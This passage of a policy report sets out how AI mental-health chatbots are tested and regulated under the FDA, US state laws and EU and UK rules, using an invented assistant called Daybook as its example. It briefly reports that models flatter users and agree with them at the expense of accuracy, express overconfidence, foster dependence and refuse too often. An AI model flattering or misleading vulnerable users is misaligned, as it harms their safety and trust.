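A student who finds Daybook too cautious can open ChatGPT in another tab. If the university reviews only Daybook, the review may lead students to leave a tested service for one that nobody has tested for this use.

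General chatbots therefore need review too. A disclaimer in a product's terms of service doesn't change what happens when people foreseeably use it for support. The American Psychological Association is not quite consistent about this. It recommends independent audits for models *intended* for wellness or mental health, which leaves out most general chatbots, but it also asks policymakers to set standards for every category of tool people use for mental health, whatever its purpose.

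The same review would be absurdly heavy for some products and too light for others. NHS England's focus groups widely supported a tiered approach, and NHS England has since asked the public whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements, and how to help small companies comply. For mental-health products, the tiers might look like this:

- **A diary with fixed questions and no generated replies.** A clinician checks the intended use, the hazards and the page that lists sources of help, then signs it off. The check takes days and needs no pilot.
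- **An assistant that writes its own replies, like Daybook.** All nine steps, with a pilot of some weeks.
- **A chatbot that its maker offers as a treatment for depression.** All nine steps and a randomised trial.
- **A general chatbot with millions of users.** All nine steps for its foreseeable use in mental health, with tens of thousands of varied test conversations. A staged release, starting with a small share of users, can take the place of the pilot.

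The tier should depend on what the product can do and who will use it, not on its label. For example, the diary moves up a tier as soon as its makers add a button that generates a reply.

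## What do laws and regulators require?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a product is legally a medical device depends mostly on what its maker claims it does. If the maker claims that it diagnoses or treats a condition, it is usually a medical device, and the maker needs evidence before selling it. A wellness app or general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a device, even when people use it in the same way.

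Daybook, the invented journaling assistant, would probably count as a wellness product while the university offered it for everyday stress. If the website said Daybook "treats depression", Daybook would almost certainly count as a medical device, even though students would get the same replies.

### Device or wellness product?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) gives the legal definition of a device, which includes products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to a disease or condition.

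Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives an example of each of the agency's three groups:

- **Not a device:** an app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress.
- **A device that the FDA chooses not to regulate actively:** an app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to help them cope. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion.
- **A device that the FDA regulates:** an app that provides behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment that a clinician supervises.

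The FDA updated its wellness guidance in January 2026. Claims to promote relaxation or manage stress count as wellness claims, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy adds self-esteem and mental acuity to the list, but notes that the product must also present a low risk to users. That condition poses a problem for chatbots, because a stress tool will attract some suicidal users.

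Most products are unregulated. The FDA's briefing paper mentions tens of thousands of mental-health apps, most of which the FDA has never reviewed. By November 2025 the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, and none of them used AI.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency, and its chair said at the start that the meeting would not cover general-purpose chatbots.

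FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that committee members discussed. In it, an adult with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot that talks like a therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

The FDA asked the committee whether benchmarking could be an alternative way to demonstrate clinically meaningful benefits and risks. Members did not endorse benchmarks as a substitute for trials in either of the agency's published summaries. They thought that generative AI might need some new measures, but most of their advice was about how to run better trials. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists what they wanted:

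- a stronger comparison than a waiting list;
- few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients;
- measures of daily functioning and patients' own reports, as well as the PHQ-9;
- a count of how often the device misses a safety event;
- testing in stages, beginning with a clinician's oversight.

The Therabot trial would not have met the first two. Members didn't decide what should replace the waiting list. Law360 reports that one of them, the psychiatrist John Torous, suggested comparing a therapy chatbot with a mindfulness app or with a bot that talks about the weather.

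To protect suicidal patients, the committee wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the chatbot and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. Members also discussed a one-tap button to connect patients to further help, including emergency services. None of these safeguards depends on the model detecting that a patient is at risk.

Members wanted the maker, after approval, to watch for declining performance, overuse and use beyond the approved purpose, and to give clinicians and patients a clear way to report harm. Outside speakers disagreed about who could achieve these aims. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, thought developers should test their own products continually while the FDA audited the process. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health-research charity, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change so often. Two speakers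 from MIT wanted companies to open their systems so that independent researchers could test them with simulated crises.

The committee became more cautious as the invented product lost its supervision:

| Version of the product | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription, for diagnosed adults | Could widen access, but carries substantial risks |
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Worth considering only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
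| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Needs close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials |
| The same, for several conditions | The highest risk of all |
| Prescription, for people aged 21 or under | Needs large trials in that age group, run by specialists |

Members believed that AI systems could not yet reliably detect suicidality, judge severity or rule out other illnesses. That belief may be partly out of date for suicidality, since recent models detected nearly all the dangers in K-Bench's simulated conversations. But the simulated users were supposed to reveal the danger eventually, and real patients may not.

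Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, came close to describing the problem with emotional benchmarks. He told the committee that AI systems score high on measures such as empathy, but warned that they also agree with users at the expense of accuracy and express high confidence when they are wrong.

### What has the FDA done since?

In January 2026 the FDA began taking applications for a pilot called TEMPO. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they supply a device to patients under a new Medicare payment scheme. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The device must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA expects companies to collect data on patient outcomes and eventually apply for authorisation.

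Two mental-health companies had joined the FDA pilot by August, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. SonderMind plans to offer a smartphone app alongside therapy or medication, but not to people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. A clinician remains responsible for each Limbic patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Clinical supervision makes exclusions much easier to apply than they would be for Daybook.

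TEMPO could produce better records of harm than the FDA has now, but it won't show whether the devices work unless the companies add a comparison group. A company can also ask for exemption from the usual research rules on informed consent and ethical review, although the FDA decides case by case.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, then in more realistic clinical conditions.

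The FDA's discussion paper gives benchmarks a larger role than the committee did, but an emotional benchmark would cover very little of the testing it proposes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten proposed areas of testing, and empathy is one part of one area, communication. Another area covers recognising danger, including how quickly the device escalates, whether it reassures people too readily and whether it sends too many people to emergency care. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.

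The FDA would test the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to its paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). AttuneBench scores models, so a developer would have to test the finished product separately even if the FDA accepted that kind of benchmark. The agency also recognises that models may have been trained on public benchmarks, that top scores may cluster and that the questions may not represent real patients.

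After benchmarking would come what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care, with its answers hidden from everyone involved in that care.
3. Have trained actors talk to it.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

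Not every device would need the fifth. The amount of evidence the FDA wanted would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not lower its rating, and advice to patients might rate as riskier than advice to clinicians because patients are less able to check it. A chatbot that treats depression without supervision would presumably rate high on both scales.

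The most contentious proposal is to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen had already warned at the November meeting that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later. His objection seems strongest for suicide risk, where monitoring may reveal a fault only after someone has died.

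None of this is policy yet. Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October, and the FDA received hundreds of them, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A law firm's alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026), warns that formal policy could take months or years. It adds that the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, which is the first thing most developers need to know.

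The FDA plans to issue guidance on the clinical evidence needed for digital mental health treatments, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still listed the guidance as under construction.

The same article quotes the US health department as saying that the FDA has not authorised any device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may define generative AI devices differently, because UpDoc's product holds a conversation but follows a fixed protocol. Neither account mentions an authorised generative AI therapist.

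For now, the closest precedent is the FDA's rule for computerised behavioural therapy. An FDA official told the committee that the rule requires software validation, a hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

### State laws on AI therapy and companions

Several US states have moved faster than the FDA. In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI in mental-health care, and California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with the user. The five laws differed considerably as enacted, and developers should check for later amendments and enforcement.

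| Law | In force from | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, AB 406 | July 2025 | Nobody may offer AI as a provider of mental-health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots are legal, with conditions | Up to $2,500 per violation |
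| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Companions need a suicide protocol and regular reminders that they aren't human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companions need a published suicide protocol | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

**Illinois** bans offering or advertising therapy, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect emotions or mental states. A high emotion-tracking score would therefore demonstrate a skill that Illinois therapists can't legally use AI for. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

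**Nevada** bans companies from offering an AI system that they have programmed to do a therapist's work, and from claiming that a system can do it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, but not to treat patients directly.

**Utah** lets companies offer mental-health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI. It restricts advertising within conversations and the sale of users' health information. A company can also gain a defence against some legal claims by filing a written safety policy with the state and following it. The policy must provide for licensed therapists to take part in development, and for testing before launch and regularly afterwards to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Of the five laws, this one comes closest to requiring a safety review, but filing a policy is optional.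 The risk standard is also hard to meet literally, because nobody knows precisely how often therapy with a human causes serious harm.

**New York** requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a long one, that they aren't talking to a human.

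**California** requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how many crisis referrals they made.

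The California and New York laws apply to companion chatbots based on what they do, regardless of their makers' health claims, so they may cover some general-purpose chatbots. But they require a referral without requiring evidence that it helps. California's reports will count a chatbot's referrals but not how many users call the crisis line. A chatbot that never recognises indirect hints that a user is suicidal could therefore make very few referrals and appear to have very few suicidal users.

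### Europe and the United Kingdom

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose, which includes claims in advertising. Software for diagnosing or treating depression is generally a device. If its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body usually has to check it. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this means showing that the output is clinically relevant, that the software works technically and that it performs as claimed in the intended patients. A benchmark score might help to show that the software works technically.

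The EU AI Act adds duties for makers of medical devices that use AI and need a notified body's approval. It classes these devices as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028. Developers should check which date now applies.

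Other parts of the Act cover chatbots that aren't devices. From August 2026, providers must tell people that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover an extreme case of a chatbot fostering dependence in a vulnerable user, but probably not ordinary flattery.

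The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so they don't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words. Adding voice might make Daybook slightly better at noticing distress, but it could also change its legal position. For example, a European university that used Daybook with a microphone to detect students' moods would need to show a medical or safety reason, because the Act otherwise bans emotion recognition in education.

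The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental-health technology in February 2025. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its purpose and on how much the software does. An app that only displays a self-help leaflet about depression is unlikely to count, but a generative chatbot that its maker offers as a treatment for depression very probably does. The maker then needs clinical evidence suited to the product's risk. However, the UK's 2002 device regulations put much software in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance.

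### Would a benchmark score satisfy any of these rules?

| Regime | Would an emotional-benchmark score be enough? | What else the developer must show or do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical device | No | Safety and effectiveness of the finished product; clinical trials under the existing rule for behavioural therapy |
| FDA, wellness product | No score needed | Low risk, and no claim to treat a condition |
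| Illinois | No | A licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| Nevada | No | No evidence would make an AI therapist legal |
| Utah | No | Disclosure and privacy; testing and therapists' involvement to gain the legal defence |
| New York | No | A suicide protocol and regular reminders |
| California | No | A published suicide protocol, disclosure and, from 2027, annual reports |
| EU device rules | No | A clinical evaluation and, for most treatment software, a notified body's approval |
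| EU AI Act | No | Risk management and human oversight if high-risk; disclosure for other chatbots |
| UK device rules | No | Clinical evidence for the intended purpose |

A developer could comply with several of these regimes without showing that the product is safe. The wellness route in the United States requires no evidence of benefit, and the operator of an AI companion in New York could meet its legal duties with a protocol that misses most indirect hints.

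### Do the rules miss the products that matter most?

Critics of the FDA's approach argue that it leaves out the chatbots most people use. Zuckerman told the committee that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The medical ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers mention health.

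The distinction also gives companies a reason to claim less. A company may need years of trials to market a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but it can sell a similar one for stress without any evidence. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

There is a practical case for the current line, though. A regulator can read a company's website far more easily than millions of private conversations. If every product people might confide in were a medical device, the FDA would have to review search engines and word processors too. Thomas Hull of Slingshot, which would bear the cost of stricter rules, told the committee that existing rules already deal with the main risks of wellness chatbots such as Ash. Slingshot's own review of Ash's conversations partly supports both sides, because the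 safety classifier missed some dangerous ones but Ash nearly always replied appropriately anyway.

Other critics say strict rules deprive people of help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Jacobson urged the FDA not to limit AI therapy to prescriptions or to single diagnoses, since many patients have several conditions and people already use unregulated chatbots.

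This criticism applies more strongly to outright bans. Under the Illinois law, a company can't offer Therabot as a therapist to someone on a waiting list, even though Therabot has been tested in a randomised trial. That person can still use a general chatbot that has never had such a trial. The ban may make people less safe if most would-be users of therapy chatbots switch to general ones, but it may help them if they look for a human therapist instead and can find one. A survey comparing Illinois with neighbouring states could show which is more common.

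Bans also help protect poorer patients, who committee members worried would get a chatbot while others got a clinician. A health system has less opportunity to make that substitution if it can't count a chatbot as therapy. Utah's approach seems a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the products available and gives companies a legal reason to test them. It would be stronger if it made testing compulsory.

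Andrew Trister of Verily told the committee that liability usually falls on the organisation that deploys a tool, not the company that developed it. Abrams worried that FDA authorisation could make this worse by shielding companies from claims by patients they had harmed. A university that adopted Daybook should therefore specify in its contract who pays if a reply contributes to a student's injury, and not assume that the language model's supplier will.
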